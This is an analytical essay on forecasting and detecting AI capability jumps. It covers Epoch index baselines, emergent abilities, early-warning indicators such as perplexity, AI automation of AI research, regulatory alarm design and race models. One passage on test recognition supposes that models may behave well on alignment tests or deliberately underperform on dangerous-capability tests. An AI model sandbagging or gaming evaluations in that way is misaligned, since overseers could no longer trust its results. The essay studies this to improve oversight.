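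The clearest candidate for a jump on this scale came in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, o1-mini scores 136.6. The best earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had scored 130.0 84 days before. I calculated the size of the jump myself from Epoch's scores, and it depends heavily on the baseline.

| Baseline | Points a year | Size of the jump |
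|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, March 2023 to June 2024 | 3.0 | 2.0 years |
| Epoch's line through the leading non-reasoning models, March 2023 to February 2025 | 6 | 8 months |
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, February to June 2024 | 11.4 | 4 months |

The first row uses the trend from GPT-4 (126.2) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0), which is 3.0 points a year. At that rate, the gain of 6.6 points equals 2.2 years of progress, or 2.0 years after subtracting the 84 days that passed. The last row uses a faster trend, so the same gain equals only seven months of progress, or about four after subtracting the 84 days. In the middle row, o1-mini was 4 points above Epoch's line, which equals eight months of progress at 6 points a year.

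Each baseline has a weakness. The first includes almost a year in which the record barely moved, from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus. The last covers less than four months. The middle one uses models released after o1-mini, so nobody could have drawn it at the time.

The scores are uncertain too. Epoch's 90 percent interval for o1-mini runs from 133.0 to 138.0, so by the first baseline the jump could be anything from nine months to 2.4 years. GPT-4's interval is wider. At the top of it, GPT-4 would be level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and there would be no earlier progress to measure the jump against. Epoch also calculates where the next non-reasoning model would have scored if the old trend had continued. The 90 percent range for mid-September 2024 extends to about 137.7 and includes o1-mini's score, so that score alone does not show that o1-mini was clearly off trend.

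The choice of baseline matters for if-then commitments. A developer that had promised to pause after any jump of more than a year would have had to pause under the first baseline, but not under the other two. It would need to choose the baseline before it knew the result.

A ten-year jump at the present pace would be about 140 points, more than the gap between the weakest and strongest models in Epoch's table. The historical survey therefore provides little evidence about jumps of this size.

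### Progress since 2024

The more lasting change in 2024 was faster progress. Since the first reasoning models, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the rate rose from about 8 points a year to about 15 in April 2024, before any reasoning model was public. If that date is right, o1-mini was an early result of a faster trend that had already begun.

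Historical jumps have often come with a change in the rate of progress. After the 1987 superconductor, record temperatures rose about 14 times as fast as before. A doubling for AI is much smaller, but the extra gains accumulate. A developer that improves by 14 points a year instead of 6 gains 8 extra points every year, which is more than o1-mini's entire step.

The new trend has been steady. Between September 2024 and June 2026, 13 models set a new record, and by my calculation none was more than 1.7 points above Epoch's line, or about six weeks ahead of it. This is partly because Epoch fitted the line to those same models. The following months are a slightly better test. By mid-August, no model in Epoch's data had beaten the June record, which left the frontier about two points below the projected line. GPT-6 Astra then scored 167 in early September, slightly above the line.

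There was no sign of one developer pulling ahead of the others in November either. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #195* that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the index. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* also lists two November reports that affect how to read the scores. In one, Epoch changed its statistical method to estimate uncertainty better, so small differences between old and new editions of the index may not reflect any change in the models. In the other, it tried six models on real tasks from its own office, and none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

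Other measurements fit the picture of steady progress less well.

The public index leaves out some of the models that matter most. Epoch's September data has no score for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected defenders in April. If it was as capable overall as Claude Fable 5, released that June, it was about two and a half months ahead of the line. I don't know whether it was that capable, but a jump of that size could happen inside a company without showing up in public data.

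Anthropic's internal version of the index covers around 300 models and hundreds of tests. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the company's report on Mythos Preview, explains how Anthropic looked for acceleration. The company split the record at an earlier model, fitted one line before the split and another after it, and divided the second slope by the first. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.28, depending on where the company put the split. All of these values indicate acceleration, but the range is too wide to determine how much. Most of the tests were also too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score less certain.

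METR estimated from its review of Anthropic that benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. This also suggests a recent acceleration that Epoch's line doesn't show. METR had seen internal data, so both could be right about what they measured.

However, Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Developers have not concentrated on training models for such conditions, which may be why the 2024 speed-up is missing there. Epoch also had only about a year of earlier results, so it could easily have missed a change. But if the difference is due to training, part of the acceleration is specific to the kinds of work that developers train for.

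### When the test runs out

METR measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes in half its attempts. The time horizon rose from under 4 minutes for GPT-4 to about three and a half hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Epoch AI finds that its growth sped up by 40 percent in October 2024, close to the change in Epoch's own index. In January 2026 METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, while several later estimates are closer to four months.

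METR could report only that Mythos Preview has a horizon of at least 16 hours, because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Mythos Preview came out two months after Opus 4.6. If horizons double every four months, a model on trend would have reached about 17 hours by then, so METR's result is consistent with no jump.

We would also expect this result if there had been a large jump. If the true horizon had been 68 hours, Mythos Preview would have been two doublings, or eight months, ahead of the trend, and METR could not have reliably told the difference. This gap is serious because existing tests are most likely to be too easy when models are stronger than any before them, which is when developers and governments most need to recognise a jump.

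### Do abilities appear suddenly?

A steady average can hide sudden changes in particular abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Wei, Tay and colleagues, started the main dispute about these changes in 2022. The paper called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On short arithmetic problems, for example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they had about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and then improved sharply.

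Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how the tests are scored. If a test gives credit only when every digit of an answer is correct, a model that gets most of the digits right scores the same as one that gets none. They rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many changes it would take to correct each answer, and the sudden rise became a gradual one. With more test questions, they also found that the smaller models scored above zero.

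They then looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests. More than 92 percent of the apparently emergent abilities there showed up under just two scoring methods, both of which mark an answer as either right or wrong. The researchers also made image-recognition models seem to acquire abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation, but noted that it works best for answers with many parts, while some of their examples were questions answered with a single choice. Later work suggests they were right that scoring doesn't fully explain the jumps. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. Even under smoother scoring, models did no better than guessing on several tests until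 their predictions reached a certain quality, and then began to improve.

*Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) identifies luck in training as another cause of jumps. The researchers trained models of the same size repeatedly from different random starting points. On some tasks, certain runs learned the skill and others failed almost completely, with few in between. The proportion of successful runs rose gradually with model size. Someone who trained only one model of each size would see a sudden jump at whichever size happened to succeed.

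Frontier developers are in roughly that position, since they can't afford to repeat their largest training runs many times. These small experiments can't establish whether the same effect occurs at that scale, but if it does, two developers with similar methods and budgets could end up with models that have quite different abilities.

I think Schaeffer and colleagues are right about many of the original examples, but this is less reassuring than it sounds, because all-or-nothing scoring sometimes measures what people care about. Partial credit helps researchers see progress, but someone making a payment needs every digit to be correct, and an attacker who gets most of the way into a network may gain nothing until the last step.

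### A test with 32 steps

In one of AISI's simulated cyberattacks, a model must complete 32 steps to take over a company network. In tests AISI reported in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, completing all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts.

The earlier calculation for a 20-step job works here too, if every step is equally hard and one failure ends the attempt.

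| Success per step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3.4% |
| 97% | 37.7% |
| 99% | 72.5% |

A success rate of 96.3 percent per step would be enough to finish three times in ten. With only ten attempts, though, the true completion rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 percent.

On the same assumptions, a model that completes 16 steps on average succeeds at about 95.3 percent of the steps it tries. Mythos Preview would then be only one percentage point better per step than Opus 4.6, and the large difference in their results would be a threshold effect rather than an abrupt rise in ability.

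But those assumptions also imply that Opus 4.6 should have finished about 22 percent of the time, and it never did. That could be bad luck, since a model with a 22 percent chance fails ten times in a row about 9 percent of the time. It seems more likely that the steps are not equally hard. If one or two difficult steps in the second half stopped Opus 4.6 every time, then Mythos Preview had learned to do something Opus 4.6 could not, and better reliability on ordinary steps would not explain the difference.

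The records of individual attempts could settle this, though the averages can't. If Opus 4.6 failed at many different points, it was probably too unreliable to finish, but if it kept stopping at the same place, it probably lacked a particular skill. Real agents can also notice a mistake and try again, which the calculation doesn't include. A model that recovers well could finish fairly often even with a much lower success rate per step.

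### Telling a real jump from a measurement effect

A few checks can separate the three kinds of event that look alike on a chart.

| Check | Abrupt rise in ability | Threshold effect | Late discovery of an ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score the same tests with partial credit | The jump remains | Progress looks gradual | The jump may remain |
| Retest older models with the newest prompts and tools | They still do badly | They get part of the way | They succeed |
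| Test rivals' current models | Most are far behind | Some are close behind | Some may already have the ability |

The second check, running both models again under the same conditions, is the most useful and the easiest to neglect. When a developer launches a model, it often compares the new model's results with figures it published for the old one months earlier. If it has improved its prompts and tools since then, some of the apparent gain comes from those improvements. Rerunning both models removes this problem but not every problem. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

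The test also has to stay the same. Artificial Analysis, a company that combines several benchmarks into an index, changed the mix twice within about a week in September 2026. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reports that Claude Fable 5.1 began with 66 points to GPT-6 Astra's 61, and that both ended with 53. Neither model had changed, but the five-point lead disappeared, and anyone comparing an old score with a new one would have thought that both models had become much worse.

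Looking at many tests is safer than looking at one. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 percent in early 2026 and Claude Fable 5 reached 88 percent by June, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. On Epoch's index, the same two models are 12.5 points apart, which is about 11 months of progress at the current rate, though they were released six and a half months apart. Scores on a single test often rise quickly once models can solve its problems, then level off because little room for improvement remains.

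The FrontierMath comparison also uses two models from the same company. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already reached about 75 percent, so Fable 5 was a much smaller jump for the field than for Anthropic. To tell whether the field has jumped, one has to compare a new model with the best earlier model from any developer, including models the public can't use.

Infrequent releases can also make steady progress look like a jump. If a company improves its internal models by a point a month and releases one every six months, outsiders see a gain of six points at once, about the size of o1-mini's step. They can correct for this only if developers disclose when they first had each model and how it scored then.

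## Can a jump be seen coming?

If developers reported how their internal models scored, outsiders would learn about a capability jump sooner, but still only after it had happened. To prepare for a jump, people need an early-warning indicator, which is a measurement that changes long enough before a dangerous capability arrives to leave time to act.

A good indicator changes early and is hard to game, meaning that a developer can't easily improve the reading while the danger stays the same. Someone with the power to act also has to see it and have decided beforehand how to respond. Otherwise, people will mostly argue about what the warning means.

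### Training inputs and loss

The earliest clue is the size of the training run that a developer is planning. Larger runs reliably reduce a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. A widely used formula is

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the amount of training text. A developer estimates the other values from small, cheap runs and can then predict the loss of a large run before paying for it. *E* is the loss that would remain however large the run was, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

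Computing power alone is a poor indicator of a coming jump when training methods are improving. The Indian Express quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's recent acceleration, so anyone watching only compute would have missed it. A model's loss falls with better methods as well as with more compute.

Developers also call this kind of loss log-perplexity. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose it gave the three tokens that came next probabilities of 50, 25 and 50 percent. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, which is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69) / 3 = 0.92. The corresponding perplexity is e^0.92, or about 2.5, which is the uncertainty of a choice among two and a half equally likely tokens. If the model raised the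 25 percent to 50, log-perplexity would fall to 0.69 and perplexity to 2.

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on some of its own code that it keeps out of training. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki matches these values to abilities. The middle column of the table below converts each value into a typical probability for the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

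| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further abilities expected, but nobody knows which |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a METR analysis, fits two straight lines to these data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 takes less than five months at the newer rate and would have taken nearly three years at the older one.

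Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until people are better able to understand and monitor AI. For example, they could wait for a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Such a limit is practical because a developer can measure perplexity throughout training and stop a run that is getting close to it.

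But perplexity misses some important advances. OpenAI concedes that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering perplexity. METR's first line falls slowly through 2024, when reasoning models helped roughly double the rate of progress on Epoch's index. A developer that had reached an agreed limit could keep making its model more capable through reinforcement learning.

The numbers are hard to interpret because the floor, *E*, is unknown. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38 percent of the error that better models could remove. If the floor is 0.30, the same step removes 13 percent. OpenAI expects small improvements near the floor to bring larger gains in ability, so progress could look slow just as it became more dangerous.

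Companies can't yet compare their pretraining figures because they train on different data and divide text into tokens differently, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their average losses per token are 1.00 and 1.25. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but a developer could still lower its loss by training on text that resembled the test. An outside body could make that harder by testing models on its own secret text.

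None of OpenAI's rivals had published comparable figures by late November, and The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no report of another developer agreeing to the proposal. For now, perplexity is useful evidence about the pace of progress at OpenAI, but developers are still some way from adopting it as a common limit.

### Predicting abilities from weaker models

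A developer can't tell from a model's loss which abilities the model will have. To predict a particular ability, the developer can measure it in weaker models and extend the trend. For all-or-nothing tasks, the developer should extend the trend in the underlying skill, as the example of a 32-step cyberattack shows.

| Model | Success per step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 87% | 1% |
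| Second | 90% | 3% |
| Third | 93% | 10% |
| Fourth, predicted | 96% | 27% |

Someone who tracked only completed attacks would see three poor results and might not expect the fourth model to be dangerous. The success rate per step gives an earlier but imprecise warning. If the fourth model gets 95 percent of steps right instead of 96, it will complete 19 percent of its attacks, and if it gets 97 percent right, it will complete 38 percent.

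Fine-tuning can provide another early sign. The developer trains a small model on examples of a task it normally fails. If the model succeeds after a little of this training, a larger model may soon succeed without it. The method only works for tasks somebody has thought of, and examples of a dangerous task can be dangerous themselves. It can also raise false alarms, since a larger model may not develop the ability without the training.

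Forecasters also have to choose which curve to extend. Epoch AI fits several, including straight lines and curves that bend upwards, and checks how well each predicts results that weren't used to fit it. This guards against choosing a curve just because it fits the past, but it doesn't help much with a new kind of model, since nobody could have fitted a curve to reasoning models before the first one existed.

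OpenAI found that a relevant test can give little warning of a jump. It had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year. When it switched to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, answers began to arrive one after another. Pachocki admits that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which level. He thinks a similar rush of discoveries could happen in deep learning research as early as 2027.

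### Testing for dangerous abilities

Developers can also test directly for a dangerous ability, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw. The results are easier to interpret than a loss curve, but they come later, because a model that passes a realistic test already has the ability. The test gives advance warning only if it is easier than the real attack or if the developer runs it on unfinished models.

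Testers can miss an ability if they don't try hard enough to elicit it. Suppose a model completes an attack in 2 percent of attempts. A tester who tries ten times has an 82 percent chance of seeing no success, while an attacker who tries 200 times has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The developer therefore needs to test with as much effort as a determined attacker, or allow for the difference in its safety margin.

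Models that recognise tests create a different problem. METR's *Notes* describe a study dated 16 November 2026 in which AI agents investigated 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. They often noticed that the setting looked fake or that the task was a honeypot, a trap meant to tempt them into misbehaving.

A model that can recognise when it is being tested could behave well on alignment tests, or deliberately do badly on tests for dangerous abilities. The study shows that models can recognise tests, but not how often they change their behaviour as a result. Pachocki expects models to recognise tests more often as perplexity falls, so a developer could lose its most direct warning just as it approaches new capabilities. More realistic tests would help, as would fine-tuning a model to see whether it had been hiding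 an ability.

### Measuring AI's contribution to AI research

AI's contribution to AI research could give the longest warning of a jump, because faster research leads to better models later. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, consider this contribution the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains. Language models largely drafted the report, under human direction, for the research organisation RAND. It suggests that planners should reconsider any forecast that assumes slow progress if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

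METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most independent study so far. Between August and October 2026, its reviewers examined internal data and interviewed about 15 key staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, with high uncertainty.

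The result relies heavily on three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. METR also warned that benchmarks favour work that is easy to check and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Both could make the acceleration look larger than it was.

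Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude leads under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports several figures, including how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks alone.

| Measure | Result | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research led by Claude | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic |
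| Growth in Anthropic's benchmark scores | 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | METR, using Anthropic's data |
| OpenAI agents' success on tasks that take people 2 to 4 hours | 23% in March 2026, 46% in October | OpenAI |
| The same for tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% in March, 35% in October | OpenAI |
| Fall in OpenAI's log-perplexity | 7 times as fast since February 2026 | METR, using OpenAI's data |
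| OpenAI's version of the Epoch index | 16.4 points a year since August 2025 | OpenAI |

The last figure comes from the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). It is only about 17 percent above Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year for the whole field, whereas Anthropic's rate nearly doubled. The comparison is rough because METR compared Anthropic with its own past, while OpenAI compared itself with the field. Still, the index shows no sign that OpenAI's general capability is growing seven times as fast, as one might have guessed from its loss curve.

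OpenAI's use of agents has grown much faster than its index. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that by October each researcher was running agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. This shows how much work people give to agents, but it is much weaker evidence of how useful that work is.

The gap is even larger in Anthropic's informal staff polls, where employees reported being about 12 times as productive with the newest internal model. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, but they could still be consistent with a doubling. If AI made half of the work needed for progress 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the whole process would take 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 54 percent, of the old time, a speed-up of 1.85. OpenAI similarly warns that the hardest tasks to automate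 will become the bottleneck.

People also misjudge their own speed. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they used AI tools from early 2025, but believed they had been faster. Those tools are now badly outdated, so the trial is little evidence of whether current ones help, but it does show why a survey is a weak basis for a safety decision. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report partly because the report relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions.

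An overall task success rate can also rise without any improvement in the agents if staff delegate more of the tasks that agents already do well. OpenAI's agents succeed in 79 percent of tasks that involve monitoring a training run but only 25 percent of those that involve writing code to run finished models. The overall rate would be 52 percent if staff assigned equal numbers of each, and about 66 percent if three quarters were monitoring tasks. OpenAI acknowledges that changes in what staff delegate may explain part of its gains.

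Evidence that agents can replace researchers is harder to find. OpenAI's staff credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. Some specialists in pretraining, the main training run, said they had developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra with the company's coding agent. OpenAI attributes the steep fall in that model's loss mostly to long-term investments in research and computing, and only to a smaller extent to automation.

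In two outside tests, agents did worse than the companies' figures might suggest. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes giving agents six days and thousands of dollars for models and computing to work on the questions behind two unpublished papers. The original authors, who knew that AI had written the resulting papers, rejected both. Neither agent spent even half of its budget for calling models, so a better set-up might have produced better work. But the agents also dismissed promising ideas after testing them on poor data, and a larger budget wouldn't necessarily fix that.

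METR ran the other test, using a public contest to train a small language model faster. The Decoder reports that human contributors needed roughly 16 hours for each one-percent improvement. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly optimised version, and they made only small contributions. Both tests are weak evidence about what the newest internal models can do, because they used models older than those behind Anthropic's latest results.

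Anthropic removed the strongest evidence from METR's public report, which makes the work harder for others to check. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledges this in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and adds that the evidence is commercially sensitive. The most informative indicator is therefore also the one a company has most reason to hide. Giving the full evidence to a regulator who must keep it confidential would at least let someone outside the company act on it.

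### How well have people predicted progress?

METR's reviewers had not expected to find much acceleration at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimate was about 2 times, with 1.3 near the bottom of the range it considered plausible. Anthropic's own earlier estimates were also lower, at 1.7 in its report on Haiku 5.5 and at least 1.5 in its report on Claude Opus 5.5, which came out about six weeks before METR's. Some of the increase came from adding newer models to the data.

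Long-range forecasts have also moved earlier. Sarma and colleagues cite two surveys of AI researchers, taken a year apart, in which the median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The median date for full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the technology, moved from 2164 to 2116. Nobody can check yet whether those dates are right, but a forecast that moves 13 years in one year is a poor basis for a fixed plan.

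Extending a trend can also give very different forecasts depending on the period chosen. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. If horizons doubled every 89 days, as METR estimated in January, a model a year later would have a horizon of about 206 hours. If they doubled every four months, which is closer to later estimates, it would have a horizon of 96 hours. METR's current tasks can't reliably measure horizons nearly that long, so it would need new tasks to find out which forecast was better.

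After METR's November report, many forecasters moved their dates earlier. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #194* that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project now expected AI to begin improving itself explosively in 2027, and that Christiano saw a material risk of an AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz thinks people have now changed their views too much, partly because they had changed them too little before. He advises them to prepare both for upheaval in 2027 and for a fairly normal world in 2029.

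If there is no upheaval in 2027, that won't prove a forecast that gave it a 25 percent chance wrong. A common way to score such forecasts is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 25 percent forecast then gets a penalty of 0.06 if the event doesn't happen and 0.56 if it does. It takes many forecasts to find out whether events that someone gives a 25 percent chance happen about a quarter of the time, and Sarma and colleagues say the field doesn't have enough resolved forecasts to do this.

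Developers could fairly quickly establish how accurate their forecasts are by recording a forecast of each model's test results before training it, then publishing the forecast with the results. Anthropic already makes such forecasts, since METR's reviewers saw some for a future model. A company whose forecasts were usually off by two months of progress could plan for a smaller surprise than one whose forecasts were usually off by a year.

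### Connecting warnings to responses

A warning also has to reach someone who has a plan. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, July 2026) proposes a system for this, based on the bank regulation that followed the 2008 financial crisis. The system would cover models that developers use internally.

The system has two layers. In the first, company testers, outside researchers or government evaluators report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and signs of misaligned behaviour to a government clearing house. Officials there judge how serious each report is and send it to a standing group of experts on that type of danger. Each group prepares its responses in advance, such as cutting a model off from the network. The clearing house can also notice when two companies cross the same threshold at about the same time, which neither company would see on its own.

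The second layer sets the strength of each model's routine precautions, using three scores.

- Effective compute-at-risk estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do. It multiplies training compute by the model's autonomy and reach, each on a scale from 0 to 1.
- Cumulative red-team hours counts the time experts have spent trying to make the model fail. Hours count for more if the experts are independent and have good access to the model.
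- The alignment robustness score, also from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

In Mehta's example, a company uses a research agent trained with 3 × 10²⁶ calculations. Its estimated autonomy is 0.70 and its reach 0.15, which gives a first score of 3.15 × 10²⁵. But the company has disclosed little about the agent's tools, so the regulator uses the upper estimates of 0.85 and 0.25. This doubles the score to 6.4 × 10²⁵. The strictest tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵, so the company faces stricter rules because it disclosed so little.

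Experts have tested the model for 1,680 hours, but most of them work for the company and their hours count for less. The weighted total is 588, below the required 1,000. A national safety institute would need another 1,030 hours to make up the difference with limited access, or 412 with full access. The robustness score is 0.62, also below the minimum of 0.75. The company must restrict the agent's network access, stop it from changing software that other systems depend on, freeze its users and tools, and arrange an independent evaluation.

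Mehta adds a Capability Surge Index to catch an industry-wide surge. It tracks how fast the first score is rising across the leading companies, along with their progress on standard tests and any dangerous-capability thresholds they have crossed. Precautions tighten as progress accelerates and relax when it slows. Averages over weeks or months would react slowly to a jump, so a single alarming test result can tighten precautions at once.

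The first score could miss an industry-wide surge because Mehta measures autonomy and reach relative to the industry's leading systems. If every company's agents became twice as autonomous, the leader would still score 1 for autonomy and no other company's score would rise. The index would have to detect the change through its other inputs. A fixed scale would avoid this problem, but someone would have to keep it meaningful as AI improved.

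Mehta calls the thresholds illustrative and proposes a voluntary pilot before any law. The proposal contains no estimate of how often the system would miss a jump or raise a false alarm, and those rates would largely determine whether companies and governments kept using it.

### Missed jumps and false alarms

Suppose regulators examine 210 models over several years, and ten of them involve a dangerous jump. The regulators can set the alarm to be sensitive, moderate or strict. The error rates below are invented.

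| Alarm | Jumps caught | Jumps missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 9 | 1 | 60 | 13% |
| Moderate | 7 | 3 | 20 | 26% |
| Strict | 4 | 6 | 4 | 50% |

Even with the moderate alarm, about three in four warnings are false. It goes off for only a tenth of the harmless models, but harmless models far outnumber dangerous ones. Regulators who expected most warnings to be real would probably stop trusting it.

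The best setting depends on how much worse a missed jump is than a false alarm. If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a missed jump does 10, the total harm is 70 for the sensitive alarm, 50 for the moderate one and 64 for the strict one. If a missed jump does 100 units of harm, the sensitive alarm is best, with a total of 160, against 320 for the moderate alarm and 604 for the strict one. The moderate alarm does the least harm when a missed jump is between about 5 and 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

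Regulators can do better by letting the sensitive alarm trigger only extra testing, which is fairly cheap, and requiring a pause only if this second test confirms the danger. If the second test detects 90 percent of the real jumps and rules out 80 percent of the false alarms, regulators catch about eight jumps and order 12 unnecessary pauses, compared with seven jumps and 20 unnecessary pauses using the moderate alarm alone. The improvement depends on the two tests making different mistakes. If a model recognises both tests and deliberately does badly on them, the second will miss the danger as easily as the first.

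## Does a strategy based only on the current situation work between rivals?

A developer that receives a clear warning must still choose a response, and the best one depends on how its rivals will react. A developer with a state-based strategy considers only the current situation. Chess players do nearly the same, because the best move depends on where the pieces stand and hardly ever on how they got there. One exception is castling, which the rules allow only if the king and the rook haven't moved, so a complete description of a chess position has to record whether they have.

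A state-based strategy can look ahead, so a developer using one may slow down today because it expects its rival to slow down in return. The strategy ignores only the past, so the developer responds the same way whether a rival got ahead by breaking a promise or through a better idea. OpenAI's clause about careless competitors works roughly like this, since it depends on what rivals have released, regardless of what they promised beforehand.

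In symbols, let *S* be the situation, such as two developers' capabilities and the state of safety research. A state-based strategy for developer *i* is a function *σᵢ*(*S*) that gives its speed of development in every situation. Let *Vᵢ*(*σᵢ*, *σⱼ*; *S*) be the value of its future profits if it uses *σᵢ*, its rival uses *σⱼ*, and they start from *S*. The two strategies form a Markov perfect equilibrium if

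*Vᵢ*(*σᵢ*, *σⱼ*; *S*) ≥ *Vᵢ*(*σᵢ*′, *σⱼ*; *S*)

for both developers, every situation *S* and every alternative strategy *σᵢ*′. In words, neither developer could gain by switching to another strategy, even in situations that would arise only after somebody made a mistake.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) proves that, in its model of an AI race, a firm whose rival ignores the past can also ignore it without losing anything.

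### Races with a single decision

In an influential early model, published by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in 2016, each developer makes only one decision, so there are no past decisions to consider. Bova, Müller and Harack restate the model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021). Each developer has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The developer with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so more safety slows a developer down. The winner's safety level is the probability that the world avoids disaster.

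In the model, the leader's safety level depends on its lead, Δ, and on enmity, *e*. Enmity is 1 if a developer thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster, and 0 if it doesn't mind losing. When all developers know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. If a capability jump increases the lead to 0.5, the leader can choose complete safety. But if the jump brings the runner-up level with the leader, the winner takes no precautions and disaster is certain. The effect of a jump therefore depends on who makes it. Armstrong and his colleagues also found that knowing more about rivals can increase the danger, because developers cut safety most when they know they are level.

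Bova and colleagues add a promise by every developer to give away part of its winnings. If the developers promised half to causes they all value as much as their own profits, losing would be half as bad. In the example with a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety level would rise from 0.4 to 0.8.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, applies a similar model to two states that each either pause or race towards superintelligence. The states tend to race when they are nearly level and don't think losing control would be very harmful. If they think it would be harmful enough, both pause. At intermediate levels of expected harm, they may face a trust dilemma, or the leader may pause while the other state races because it sees a chance to overtake. In that last case, a jump that widened the lead could make the leader more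 careful without restraining its rival.

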